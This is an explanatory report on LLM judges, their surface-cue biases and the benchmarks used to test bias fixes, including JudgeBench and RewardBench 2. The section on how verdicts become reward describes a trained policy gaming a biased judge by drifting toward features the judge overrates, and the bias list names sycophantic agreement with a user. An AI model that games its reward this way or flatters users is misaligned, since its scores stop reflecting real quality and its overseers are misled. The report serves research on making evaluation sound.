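# Benchmarks for testing whether LLM judge bias fixes work

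## LLM judges, their biases and what a fix must show

An LLM judge is a large language model that evaluates other language models' answers, either by scoring one answer or by picking the best of several. Developers use judges because many questions people ask chatbots have no single correct answer that a program could check, and because human graders are slow and expensive. Judges rank competing models on benchmarks and supply the reward in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from scores on its own answers.

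It is well documented that extra length, bold headings or an impressive citation can change an LLM judge's verdict even when the content stays the same. Such a feature is a surface cue if it should not affect the verdict under the stated criterion. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) points out that this depends on the criterion. Citations, for example, are irrelevant to which final answer is correct, but they do matter if the judge is asked which answer a reader could trace to its evidence.

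A bias fix is any change meant to stop a judge from rewarding surface cues. Researchers have proposed many fixes and built benchmarks to test whether the fixes work and what else they change.

### What a judge does

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of LLM judges. In pairwise comparison, the judge reads a question and two answers, then picks a winner or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it scores one answer, say from 1 to 10. The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of models, since n models make n(n−1)/2 pairs, or 45 for ten models and 4,950 for a hundred. Single-answer grading avoids this growth but can miss small differences between answers. With GPT-4 as the judge, pairwise verdicts agreed with those of human experts 85% of the time, excluding ties, while the experts agreed with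 one another 81% of the time.

A reward model judges an answer to a question by outputting a single number instead of text. Developers usually train it on pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one, then use its scores as the reward when training a language model. It can also compare two answers, preferring the one with the higher score. Reward models count as LLM judges too, and most of what follows applies to them.

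A judge that writes out its verdict needs instructions, and these often include a rubric: the written criteria and score levels that it has to apply. A short invented example:

> Compare two answers to a user's question. Score each for accuracy and completeness.
>
> Accuracy: 3 if every claim is correct, 2 if a minor claim is wrong, 1 if the main claim is wrong.
>
> Completeness: 3 if the answer covers the whole question, 2 if it omits a detail, 1 if it leaves part of the question unanswered.
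>
> Ignore length and layout. Explain your scores in two sentences, then end with one verdict: A, B or tie.

The question and the two answers follow. The line about length and layout is already a bias fix, but a line like it may not be enough. Zheng and colleagues' standard prompt told the judge to avoid position bias, but when they swapped the order of two similar answers, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict in only 65% of cases, and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, in 23.8%.

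### The common biases

Suppose a user asks whether 0.9 or 0.11 is the larger number, a question that Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, use to illustrate a dozen biases. One answer correctly says 0.9 and the other says 0.11. Six biases could make the wrong answer win:

- Position: the judge picks whichever answer comes first, and the wrong one comes first.
- Length: the wrong answer spends a paragraph on decimal places, and the right one is a single line.
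- Formatting: the wrong answer puts its conclusion in bold under a heading.
- Authority: the wrong answer cites a textbook, which may not exist.
- Agreement with the user, or sycophancy: the user mentioned believing that 0.11 was larger, and the wrong answer says they are right.
- Preference for the judge's own model family: a Gemini model is judging, and another Gemini model wrote the wrong answer.

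A reward model that scores each answer separately can have length bias but not position bias. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that reward models also favour longer responses.

Two of the six are hard to establish, because a judge may prefer text from its own model family when that text is better. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) raises this problem about tests in which a model compares its own writing with another model's. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than human graders did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher, but they declined to call this a bias because they could not hold quality fixed.

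A judge's preference for formatted answers may also be legitimate, since headings and lists can make an answer easier to read. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) showed two people and five LLM judges 30 pairs of answers with the same content, one formatted and one in plain prose. The people chose the formatted version 57% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it 97% of the time. There were only two human annotators, one of them Soumik, but a 40-point gap is hard to explain by readability. GPT-4o chose the formatted version 53% of the time, close to the human rate.

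### Bias and plain error

A judge can also be wrong because it cannot tell that an answer is wrong. For example, it may accept the claim that the square root of 36 is 7 even when no heading or citation has misled it. Zhou and colleagues use a formula to separate this kind of error from bias. Ideally, the verdict depends only on Q, how well each answer does the task, so verdict = f(Q). In practice, verdict = f(Q, Z, C), where Z stands for irrelevant features of the answers and C for irrelevant features of the setting, such as the order of the answers. A bias is a systematic change in the verdict when Z or C changes but Q does not, while an error is a wrong estimate of Q.

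*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* defines bias more broadly, using the catalogue of an earlier test collection called CALM, which lists overlooking a logical mistake as a bias. Zhou and colleagues object that this confuses what a judge cannot do with what it prefers. Their narrower definition is more helpful for choosing a fix, because telling a judge to ignore headings will not improve its arithmetic. It also suggests testing the judge again with the cue, such as headings, removed. If the verdict is now right, the cue caused the error. If it is still wrong, the judge probably could not detect the mistake.

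Some failures fit neither description well. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 could solve an elementary sum about book prices when asked directly, but when it had to judge two answers to the sum, they misled it into endorsing a wrong total. Having the judge solve each problem first, then putting its solution into the prompt as a reference, cut wrong verdicts on a small set of maths questions from 14 in 20 to 3 in 20. This remedy is limited because it relies on the judge's own solution. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) cites earlier research finding that judges without a reference struggle to assess correctness when they cannot answer the question themselves.

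### Three kinds of fix

The easiest fix is to edit the prompt or the rubric. A developer can tell the judge to ignore citations, define the score levels more precisely, or require step-by-step reasoning before the verdict. These edits don't change the model's weights and usually require no extra model calls. They are of little use for a typical reward model, which has no instructions to edit.

Developers can also change the procedure around the judge. The standard example is to run each comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time, and to keep the verdict if both runs agree and otherwise record a tie. This doubles the number of judge calls. Developers can also take a majority vote over several runs, or remove citations from the answers before the judge reads them.

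The most expensive fix is to retrain the judge. Zhou and colleagues, for instance, had GPT-4o write extra wrong answers with a particular cue, such as a confident tone or neat formatting, then trained judges to prefer the correct answer anyway. This works for both reward models and judges that write out their verdicts. However, the judge can overfit to these examples and get worse at ordinary judging.

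### How verdicts become reward

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, typically writes several answers to the same prompt, and the judge scores each one. The training algorithm then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If there is a rubric, the judge may mark each criterion as met or not met. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses the weighted share of criteria met as the reward, so an answer that meets criteria of weight 3 and 1 but fails one of weight 2 earns 4/6. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), technical reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 suggest that these models' developers use rubric-like criteria somewhere in training or data preparation.

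A small bias can do a lot of damage here. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

If a judge scores eight answers of equal quality and gives three of them an undeserved half point for having headings, then, noise aside, those three land above the group's average and the other five below it, so the update makes headings more likely. Noise tends to cancel out over thousands of updates, but bias keeps pushing the same way, so the policy drifts towards whatever the judge overrates. Wang and colleagues reproduced this drift by planting known biases in a judge. As Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) stress in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, training reinforces a pattern only if the policy produces it and the judge rewards it. *Blind Spots Travel,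 Knowledge Stays Home* describes how a mild preference in the judge can then become a rule in the trained model.

### Four questions for any fix

1. Did the target bias fall? To find out, one adds the cue to an answer, leaves its substance alone, and counts how often the verdict changes. On its own this proves little, because a judge that called every pair a tie would get a perfect result.

2. Did accuracy hold? Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the gold labels, meaning the verdicts that the benchmark counts as correct. A fix can lower it. Soumik tried judging in both orders on LLMBar, a test set in which the worse answer has some superficial appeal, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 73.4% to 62.3%. The procedure had turned correct verdicts into ties.

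3. Can the judge still see real differences? The ability to pick the better answer when the gap is real but moderate is the judge's resolution. A test made up of plainly right and plainly wrong answers will not reveal its loss. The general point is that a verdict should stay put when an edit changes nothing of substance, and should move when an edit does.

4. Did another bias grow? Soumik measured length bias on a scale from −1 (always prefers the shorter answer) to +1 (always prefers the longer), using answers padded with filler. A fix that combined a rubric, step-by-step reasoning and judging in both orders moved GPT-4o from −0.04 to +0.28. The judge had been close to neutral on length before the fix.

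An invented example shows how a fix can pass the first question and fail the third. A developer finds that a judge favours answers with citations, and adds an instruction to ignore citations and return a tie unless one answer is clearly wrong. The developer runs the judge on 100 pairs of answers before and after the change. In 40 pairs, the answers have the same content but one has citations added, so the gold label is a tie. In another 30, the answer with citations is wrong and the other is right. In the last 30, both answers reach the right conclusion, but the one with citations skips a necessary reasoning step, so the gold label is the answer without citations.

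| Pairs | Verdict | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 with equal content | Tie (correct) | 14 | 38 |
| | Cited answer wins | 24 | 1 |
| | Plain answer wins | 2 | 1 |
| 30 with one wrong answer | Right answer wins (correct) | 28 | 28 |
| | Wrong answer wins | 2 | 2 |
| 30 with a skipped step | Better answer wins (correct) | 18 | 4 |
| | Worse, cited answer wins | 10 | 0 |
| | Tie | 2 | 26 |

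With the new prompt, the target bias almost disappears. On pairs with equal content, wins for the cited answer fall from 24 to 1. Accuracy rises from 60 correct verdicts in 100 to 70. But the judge now finds the better answer in only 4 of the 30 pairs with a skipped step, down from 18. The gain on pairs with equal content hides this loss in the accuracy figure, so a developer who looked only at the first two results would adopt the new prompt. Because the test varied only citations, it doesn't show whether some other bias grew.

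The numbers are made up, but the pattern is real. Zhao and colleagues found that stronger instructions against citations cut three commercial judges' preference for the worse, cited answer from as much as 50.5% of pairs to zero. Accuracy on clear right-or-wrong pairs stayed at 93% or above, but the judges began to return ties on pairs where human annotators had confirmed a moderate difference in quality. Such ties make closely matched models harder to rank on a leaderboard. They are arguably worse when the judgments are used as a reward, because a policy that earns the same for an argument with a missing step as for a complete one isn't trained to supply the step.

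## JudgeBench, a test of whether judges recognise correct answers

A developer checking whether a bias fix has made a judge less accurate needs pairs of answers whose gold labels are hard to dispute. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) has 350 such pairs, built from exam questions, logic puzzles, competition mathematics and programming problems. Each pair has one right answer and one wrong answer, and the labels come from automatic checks against known solutions.

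### Why not use human votes?

Most earlier benchmarks for judges used people's votes between two answers as the gold label, and a judge scored a point for each vote it matched. Tan and colleagues think this works for simple requests but not for hard questions. Crowd workers on a time limit can't verify a complex proof or trace a program, so they may vote for the answer that sounds more plausible or is longer. A benchmark with such labels would reward a judge for the same biases that a fix should remove.

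One example in the JudgeBench paper is a question about how many bits a noisy channel can carry when its output power is limited. The output includes the noise, so one answer subtracts the noise power first and correctly arrives at 0.5 bits. The other treats the whole limit as signal power and gets 0.7925. Both answers use the standard formula in a few tidy lines, so a hurried voter would have little reason to pick the correct one.

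Tan and colleagues therefore rank the criteria. An answer must first follow the instructions, then be correct, and style matters only when comparing answers that do both. If the question is "What is the capital of Spain?", "Barcelona" beats "1+1=2" because it at least attempts to answer the question. A correct answer beats "Barcelona", even if the wrong answer is better presented.

### Building the pairs

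The method works on any dataset that comes with known solutions and a way to check answers against them:

1. Choose hard questions. Tan and colleagues took college-level multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, reasoning puzzles and competition maths from LiveBench, and programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench.
2. Have one strong model answer each question several times. They used GPT-4o.
3. Check every answer automatically. The checking programs sometimes rejected a correct answer over a small formatting slip, so a second model, GPT-4o-mini, also compared each answer with the solution. Tan and colleagues dropped any answer on which the two checks disagreed. Otherwise a "wrong" answer might have been wrong only in its layout.
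4. Discard the questions that the model always got right or always got wrong, and pair a right answer with a wrong one for each question that remains.

Further random filtering to balance the subjects left 154 pairs on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding.

JudgeBench takes both the right and the wrong answer in each pair from GPT-4o, so the two tend to look alike, and neither gains an advantage if the judge favours its own model family. Taking them from different models would have been easier, but a judge could then pick the right answer by recognising the better model's tone, layout or length. A weaker model's mistakes may also be too obvious. The pairs are hard to judge, since GPT-4o got these questions right on some attempts and wrong on others.

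The drawback is that the pairs may be unusually hard for the model that wrote the answers. Tan and colleagues checked this by building 270 more pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. Claude's accuracy as a judge was 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs and 44.8% on its own. GPT-4o and three other models also scored 1 to 7 points lower on Claude's pairs, so part of Claude's drop comes from those pairs being harder in general. Developers can still use the pairs to compare a judge before and after a fix, but ranking judges on them is unfair to the one that wrote the answers.

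### Scoring in both orders

JudgeBench gives the judge each pair twice, with the answers swapped the second time. The judge gets the point if it picks the right answer both times, or picks it once and declares a tie once. Two ties or two contradictory verdicts count as an error.

This makes the scores lower than they would be with a single order, and it means that the score from guessing depends on how the judge guesses. Tan and colleagues put random guessing at 50%, which is right for a judge that picks an answer at random and then sticks to it. A judge that chose at random each time would score 25%, and one that always chose the first answer would score zero. So the 13.1% reported for PandaLM, an early model trained specifically for judging, doesn't necessarily mean that it preferred wrong answers.

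The rule also favours typical reward models, because they have no position bias. Skywork's reward model, trained from Llama 3.1 8B, scored 62.3%, while the original Llama model scored 40.9% when prompted as a judge. Some of that gap may come from the Llama judge's inconsistent verdicts.

### From near guessing to 93%

In 2024 JudgeBench was very hard. GPT-4o scored 50.9% with a prompt that asked only for a preference, and 56.6% with a longer one that told it to write its own reference answer before comparing the two responses. Models trained to reason at length did much better, and o3-mini, from early 2025, scored 80.9%.

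The best scores are now above 90%. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) ran fifteen LLM judges on all 350 pairs in both orders, with no ties allowed and no written explanation. The table compares some of their results with those of Tan and colleagues (2024–25). The prompts differed, so small gaps between the two sets mean little.

| Judge | Tested | Right in both orders |
|---|---|---|
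| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 2024–25 | 50.9% |
| GPT-4o, reference answer first | 2024–25 | 56.6% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 2024–25 | 80.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2026 | 58.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2026 | 82.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2026 | 83.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2026 | 88.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2026 | 91.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | 92.9% |

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports higher figures of 96.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 95.6% for Claude Opus 4.6, but it scored one verdict per pair, excluded ties, and switched off built-in reasoning in several models, including Gemini. Li and colleagues, using a single order, got 87.4% for the same Gemini model. GPT-5.4, by contrast, scored higher in Li and colleagues' set-up (90.9%) than in Norman and colleagues' (81.2%). A developer who tests a fix should therefore run the old and new versions of the judge in an identical set-up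 rather than take the "before" score from another paper.

JudgeBench still separates strong judges from middling ones, and does so better than older tests. Norman and colleagues measured 21 judges' agreement with the gold labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa ranged from 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench, but only from 0.38 to 0.51 on MT-Bench, whose labels are human preferences. Li and colleagues also found a wider gap on JudgeBench when they compared GPT-6 with JEV, a cheap commercial judge that returns a verdict and probabilities but no text. The two tied at 92.5% on RewardBench, an older collection of mostly easier pairs. On JudgeBench, with each pair shown in only one order, JEV scored 78.6% and GPT-6 scored 93.1%. A recent Skywork reward model scored 94.0% on RewardBench and 71.1% on JudgeBench.

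JudgeBench barely separates the very best judges, with GPT-6 and GPT-5.6 only four pairs apart. A member of Li and colleagues' team reviewed all 24 pairs that GPT-6 got wrong in the single-order test, without seeing the labels, and a co-author settled disputed cases. They agreed with the gold label in 5 pairs, sided with GPT-6 in 2, and couldn't choose in the other 17, in several cases because both answers seemed acceptable. If they are right, GPT-6 made about five clear errors in 350 pairs. JudgeBench can therefore show that a fix made a judge this strong worse, but there is almost no room for it to show an improvement. Reward models and cheaper judges still have plenty of room to improve.

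### What the score says about a bias fix

JudgeBench mostly measures whether a judge can work out the answer. Tan and colleagues had four models solve the questions, and three of them scored within about two points of their accuracy as judges. The gaps were larger within individual subjects. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 88.1% of the coding problems but judged only 64.3% of the coding pairs correctly, while GPT-4o solved 58.9% of the maths problems and judged 75.0% of the maths pairs correctly.

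This makes the benchmark useful for detecting fixes that damage a judge's reasoning. Suppose a developer shortens a prompt to stop the judge from dwelling on style, but also deletes the instruction to work out a reference answer first. GPT-4o's scores suggest how large the resulting drop could be, since it got 20 fewer pairs right with the plain prompt than with the prompt that included the reference answer. Retraining can also change the score a lot. Two judges that Skywork trained from Llama 3.1 models beat the untrained originals by 12.6 points at the smaller size and 5.1 at the larger, so a retrained judge that lost some of its reasoning ability could well show a drop of similar size.

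Position bias is the only bias that JudgeBench tests on purpose, which it does by showing judges each pair in both orders. GPT-4.1 judged 71.7% of pairs correctly in a single order but only 58.3% correctly in both. Li and colleagues found 92 pairs on which it chose the same position both times, and in 82 of them it chose the first. A fix that removed this bias would raise its two-order score considerably. GPT-6's score fell by only 0.2 points when the second order was added, so it has hardly any position bias to fix.

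A good score on JudgeBench can't show that a length or formatting bias has gone, because nobody varied those cues deliberately. Li and colleagues found that the two answers' word counts were within about 15% of each other in 169 of the 350 pairs. In the remaining 181, the longer answer was correct 49.7% of the time. A preference for long answers would therefore help the judge about as often as it hurt, so removing it might not change the score.

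Results can be very different on tests that, unlike JudgeBench, vary style. Li and colleagues also used RM-Bench, which presents each answer in concise, detailed and formatted versions. The Skywork reward model's accuracy was 87.3% when both answers had the same style and 70.6% when the wrong one was more elaborate. GPT-6's fell only from 91.8% to 90.1%. A developer could not have detected Skywork's drop from a JudgeBench score, which is one reason later researchers extended JudgeBench with biases they had found in judges.

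The labels are also limited because they depend on the final answer, not the reasoning behind it. In one pair about a falling parachutist, the answer labelled correct picks the right option, 345 metres, after a flawed derivation. JEV preferred the other answer, which ends at 270 metres. A developer who wants a judge to reward sound reasoning might not count that as a clear mistake.

### How small a gain can 350 pairs show?

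After finding the parachutist pair, Li and colleagues changed JEV's rubric to put the correctness of the final answer first. Its accuracy rose from 78.6% to 79.4%, a gain of three pairs. This gain could easily be luck, because a different set of 350 questions would have given a slightly different score.

The usual 95% margin of error for one accuracy figure depends on the accuracy p and the number of pairs n:

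margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a judge that scores 60% on JudgeBench, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4/350) = 0.051, or about 5 points either way, so its accuracy on questions of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 65%. The margin is 2.7 points for a judge that scores 93%. It is about 15 points for a judge that scores 60% on the 42 coding pairs alone, so claims about a single subject need a lot of caution. By the same formula, GPT-4o's 50.9% in 2024 was indistinguishable from 50%, and its 56.6% exceeded 50% by only slightly more than the margin of error.

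A rise from 60% to 62% or 63%, or a fall of the same size, therefore doesn't prove that a fix helped or harmed the judge. If the two scores came from separate sets of questions, they would need to differ by about 7 points to be distinguishable from chance, since both are uncertain. Developers normally run both versions on the same pairs, and a paired test, which looks only at the pairs where the verdicts differ, can detect smaller changes. Even with pairing, Li and colleagues could not show that the rubric edit helped, because the 95% interval for the change ran from a loss of 1.1 points to a gain of 3.1.

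More pairs help slowly. Bringing the margin at 60% down to 2 points would take about 2,300 of them.

### Supplied documents and code

Many chatbots answer from documents supplied by a search system or the user, which changes what "correct" means. Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Does Context Matter?*, built ContextualJudgeBench for this setting, with 2,000 pairs in eight groups. Like Tan and colleagues, they rank the criteria. A judge should first check that an answer refuses when the documents lack the information and responds when they contain it. The judge should then consider faithfulness to the documents, followed by completeness and finally conciseness.

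A program can't check most of this, so the labels are less certain than JudgeBench's. Some come from existing human ratings. For others, a language model wrote a deliberately worse answer, for example by adding claims that the documents don't support or by padding a good answer with quotations. The best model in 2025, OpenAI's o1, picked the right answer in both orders in 55.3% of pairs. The margin of error is about 2 points for all 2,000 pairs and about 6 points for a single group of 250.

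The last two criteria are useful for testing a length fix. A judge that had learned to prefer short answers might do better on the conciseness pairs and worse on the completeness pairs. The drop on the completeness pairs could be smaller, because Xu and colleagues kept some of the incomplete answers about as long as the complete ones.

Code suits JudgeBench's original method well, since running a program against tests gives a reliable label of whether it is correct. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 26 judges on writing code, repairing it and writing unit tests. Reasoning mattered more than size here too, and the small reasoning model Qwen3-8B could beat models of up to 70 billion parameters that don't reason at length.

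They also edited the material in ways that should not change the verdict, such as reordering the answers, renaming variables and inserting misleading comments. Renaming a variable or adding a comment doesn't change what a program does, yet all the judges were significantly unstable under such edits. A judge can therefore pick the working program in the original pair but reject it after its variables are renamed, and accuracy on unedited pairs would not reveal this.

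## RewardBench 2, a test of picking one good answer out of four

JudgeBench tests whether a judge can spot the correct answer to a hard question. Judges also have to rate everyday chat, refusals of harmful requests and answers that must obey a precise rule, and a bias fix could make them worse at any of these. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) covers all of them with 1,865 prompts. Most prompts have one good answer and three bad ones, and the judge has to rank the good one first.

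### Why Ai2 replaced the original

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released the first RewardBench in March 2024 and called it the first benchmark for reward models, according to VentureBeat's *Your AI models are failing in production*. Its 2,985 pairs of answers cover ordinary chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. In many of the pairs, the worse answer has a subtle but verifiable fault, such as a bug or a factual error (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, *RewardBench*, 2025).

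Top scores soon left little room for improvement. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports a score of 95.0% for the reward model INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, and *Beyond Length Scaling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports similar scores for two general-purpose models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash.

Another weakness was that many prompts came from existing test sets such as AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, which developers also use to evaluate the chatbots they train. A reward model's score might predict a chatbot's score only because the two tests share prompts. The official RewardBench leaderboard, now frozen, carries a warning that many top models trained on contaminated data. In some subsets, a response's length alone is a good guide to its label. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the old and new versions agreed less closely for other developers' reward models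 than for their own, which suggests that some developers had tuned their models to the old test.

Models score about 20 points lower on the new version. INF-ORM, for example, gets 76.5%.

### The prompts and their labels

About 70% of the prompts are questions that people asked chatbots. Most of these are previously unpublished questions from WildChat, a project that collects conversations with users' consent. Malik and colleagues compared the prompts with twenty widely used evaluations and found no overlap. They took the safety prompts from an existing collection, CoCoNot, and wrote the Ties prompts themselves.

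| Domain | Prompts | Fault in the bad answers | Label check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Factual errors, often small | Two language models had to agree |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Break a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" | A program tested the rule, and researchers read every item |
| Math | 183 | Wrong result | Majority vote among model answers, then researchers read every item |
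| Safety | 450 | Comply with a request that a model should decline | GPT-4o applied written rubrics, then researchers read every item |
| Focus | 495 | Answer a different question | Researchers checked the method, not every item |
| Ties | 102 | Wrong, though several other answers are right | Researchers checked by hand |

The labels are most reliable where a program or a person checked every item. In the factuality domain, GPT-4o instead sorted answers into accurate and inaccurate, then Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked the most accurate of each four. Malik and colleagues dropped the roughly 30% of items on which the two models disagreed. This removes many mistakes, but a bias that both models share could remain in the gold labels.

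For the focus domain, a language model slightly rewrote each prompt, and answers to the rewritten prompts count as bad answers to the original. For example, one user asked for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, and a bad answer describes the bombings' environmental effects.

In the precise instruction following subset, all four answers to a prompt come from the same model. Otherwise a judge might have to choose between a poor answer that follows the instruction and a good one that doesn't, and it isn't obvious which should win.

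The benchmark's answers come from 20 models, partly because reward models slightly favour text from the model they were built on. Malik and colleagues found this by having reward models built on Tulu, Llama and Qwen rank the same answers to 977 prompts. Each group ranked answers from its own base model higher than the other groups did. Differences in quality can't explain this, because all the groups ranked the same answers.

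### One good answer against three bad ones

Outside the Ties domain, a reward model gets a point only if it scores the good answer above all three bad ones. Random guessing therefore scores 25% on average, compared with 50% on a test made of pairs.

The format is also harder for a good judge. Suppose a judge prefers the good answer in 90% of separate pairs. If its errors were independent, it would win all three comparisons with probability

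0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729

or about 73%. Real errors are not independent, because the good answer's score is the same in all three comparisons. If that score is too low, the answer may lose to several rivals at once. A judge that is right on 90% of pairs could score as much as 90% if its errors all fell on the same prompts, and as little as 70% if no prompt had more than one.

Published figures suggest that errors tend to fall on the same questions. In Zhang and colleagues' results, an older Skywork reward model is right on 79.7% of RewardBench 2 pairs, which would give it an official score of about 51% if its errors were independent. *BiArbiter* (2026) reports an official score of 71.7%. The two sources may weight the domains differently, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 20 points. Zhang and colleagues' figure of 92.1% for DeepSeek-V3.2 is also a share of pairs, so it does not show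 a record official score.

A general-purpose language model can either compare all four answers and pick the best, or rate each one separately from 1 to 10. Separate ratings often produce ties, so a good answer that ties for first with one other gets half a point, and one that ties with all three gets a quarter. Malik and colleagues report the higher of the model's two scores, so a developer testing a fix should use the same method throughout.

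### Equally good answers

The Ties domain has questions with many right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". It tests two things. Every right answer should outscore every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong should be larger than the spread among the right answers. Here are invented scores from two reward models:

| Answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 9.0 | 7.2 |
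| Green | 8.1 | 7.0 |
| Violet | 6.0 | 6.8 |
| Pink (wrong) | 5.0 | 3.0 |

Both models pass the first test, since violet scores higher than pink. In the second test, the gap is the distance from the lowest-scoring right answer to the highest-scoring wrong one. Model A fails because its gap of 1.0 is smaller than its spread of 3.0, while Model B passes with a gap of 3.8 and a spread of 0.4. The domain score is a weighted combination of the two tests.

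Model A's preference for red over violet is arbitrary and would do harm in reinforcement learning. If a policy gave these four answers, their average score under model A would be 7.0. Violet scores below that, so the update would make this correct answer less likely. Under model B the average is 6.0, and all three correct answers score above it.

Ties is the only domain that measures preferences between equally good answers, which is where a bias has its effect. Questions in the other five domains have just one good answer, so a judge loses no points for preferring a bulleted version of it to a plain one. Ties also catches crude overcorrection, because a judge that scored everything alike after a fix would fail the first test. But an answer that only names a colour has no headings or citations, so it can't reveal a bias toward them, and a large spread in scores doesn't show which feature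 caused it. The wrong answers are also plainly wrong, so the domain barely tests whether a judge can distinguish answers of similar quality.

A judge that only picks a winner has no scores to compare, and papers handle this in different ways. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves the domain out. *VERA* (Xu, Razak and colleagues, 2026) counts a correct pick as a full success, which gives its small judges 93% or more. GPT-4o gets 78.2% under the official rules, so averages that include one kind of score can't be compared with averages that include the other.

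### Scores from 2025 to 2026

The table gives some of the scores that Malik and colleagues reported, with GPT-4o's taken from the same leaderboard. Skywork is an 8-billion-parameter reward model, and LMUnit is a 72-billion-parameter model trained for judging.

| Judge | Average | Precise instructions | Focus | Math | Safety | Factuality | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 84.1 | 66.3 | 98.4 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 84.6 | 81.2 |
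| LMUnit | 82.1 | 54.4 | 96.8 | 72.7 | 91.3 | 87.2 | 90.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5 | 61.9 | 80.5 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 75.5 | 81.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 76.5 | 41.9 | 86.2 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 82.7 | 83.7 |
| GPT-4o | 64.9 | 33.1 | 72.9 | 62.3 | 86.2 | 56.8 | 78.2 |

Precise instruction following was by far the hardest domain, and Claude Opus 4 was right on fewer than half of its prompts. Judges with similar averages could have very different strengths. For example, Skywork beat Gemini by 18 points on focus but trailed it by 12 on maths.

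The best averages have risen little since. *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, June 2026) reached 85.0% by giving Qwen3.5-27B a library of rubrics, checklists and tools to consult as needed, and 86.0% by adding material specific to each prompt. The margin of error on a six-domain average at this level is roughly 2 points, so neither score is clearly better than the earlier 84.1%. Ordinary prompted judges have improved more. The same Qwen model scored 81.1% without the library, enough to have ranked above Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025.

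Figures for the newest frontier models are scarce. Li and colleagues ran an unofficial test on 100 of the prompts, in which GPT-6 scored 75%, another version of Skywork-Reward-V2 79% and the cheap judge JEV 73%. Each score has a margin of error of about 8 points, which is too wide to rank the three, but the results suggest that the benchmark is still hard.

Progress on precise instructions is uneven. One judge in *Beyond Rubrics* reached 73.9%, but on only 60 prompts, because the other 100 were used to develop the method. *BiArbiter*, a 4-billion-parameter judge from November 2026, scored 95.6% on focus but 44.4% on precise instructions.

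### Does the score predict anything useful?

A developer can use a judge without training on its verdicts by generating N answers and keeping the one the judge scores highest, a method called best-of-N. Malik and colleagues tested whether RewardBench 2 scores predict how well best-of-N works with a given judge. Tulu 3 8B SFT, a fairly weak language model, wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven standard evaluations, including tests of maths, coding and factual knowledge. Each of 113 reward models scored the answers, and the answer it scored highest counted as the response.

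The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and its average result on the seven evaluations was 0.87, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Squaring it gives 0.76, so benchmark scores account for about three quarters of the variation in average results between reward models. Factuality was the most predictive domain. Focus and Ties were less predictive, probably because the seven evaluations barely test those skills.

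This is good evidence that the benchmark separates bad reward models from good ones, but weaker evidence of how well it measures a small change in one judge. The 113 reward models covered a wide range of scores, which makes a high correlation easier to get. Malik and colleagues list one reward model that scored 60.0% on the benchmark and 53.6 on the best-of-16 tasks, and another that scored much higher on the benchmark (68.7%) but slightly lower on the tasks (52.4).

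The result also depends on the weak model that wrote the answers. When Malik and colleagues tried stronger models, more of the 16 answers were correct, so it mattered less which one the reward model chose. Chen and colleagues saw the same effect with ten answers per question from the much larger Qwen2.5-72B. On a set of school maths problems, a plain judge chose correctly 97.7% of the time, and a perfect judge could only have reached 97.9%. The benchmark predicted reinforcement learning results much less accurately.

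### Before and after a bias fix

RewardBench 2 is good for detecting fixes that make a judge worse overall. Chen and colleagues pasted their library, including its advice on controlling bias, into the judge's prompt instead of letting the judge look up what it needed. The average score fell from 81.1% to 77.7%. A developer who adds a long list of warnings to a prompt could cause a similar loss.

A rise in the RewardBench 2 score is harder to interpret. When Chen and colleagues also added the material specific to each prompt, the average rose to 84.6%, but accuracy on RM-Bench, which varies the style of the answers, fell from 89.8% to 74.9%. Style may not fully explain the drop, but a developer who ran only RewardBench 2 would have missed it and adopted the new prompt.

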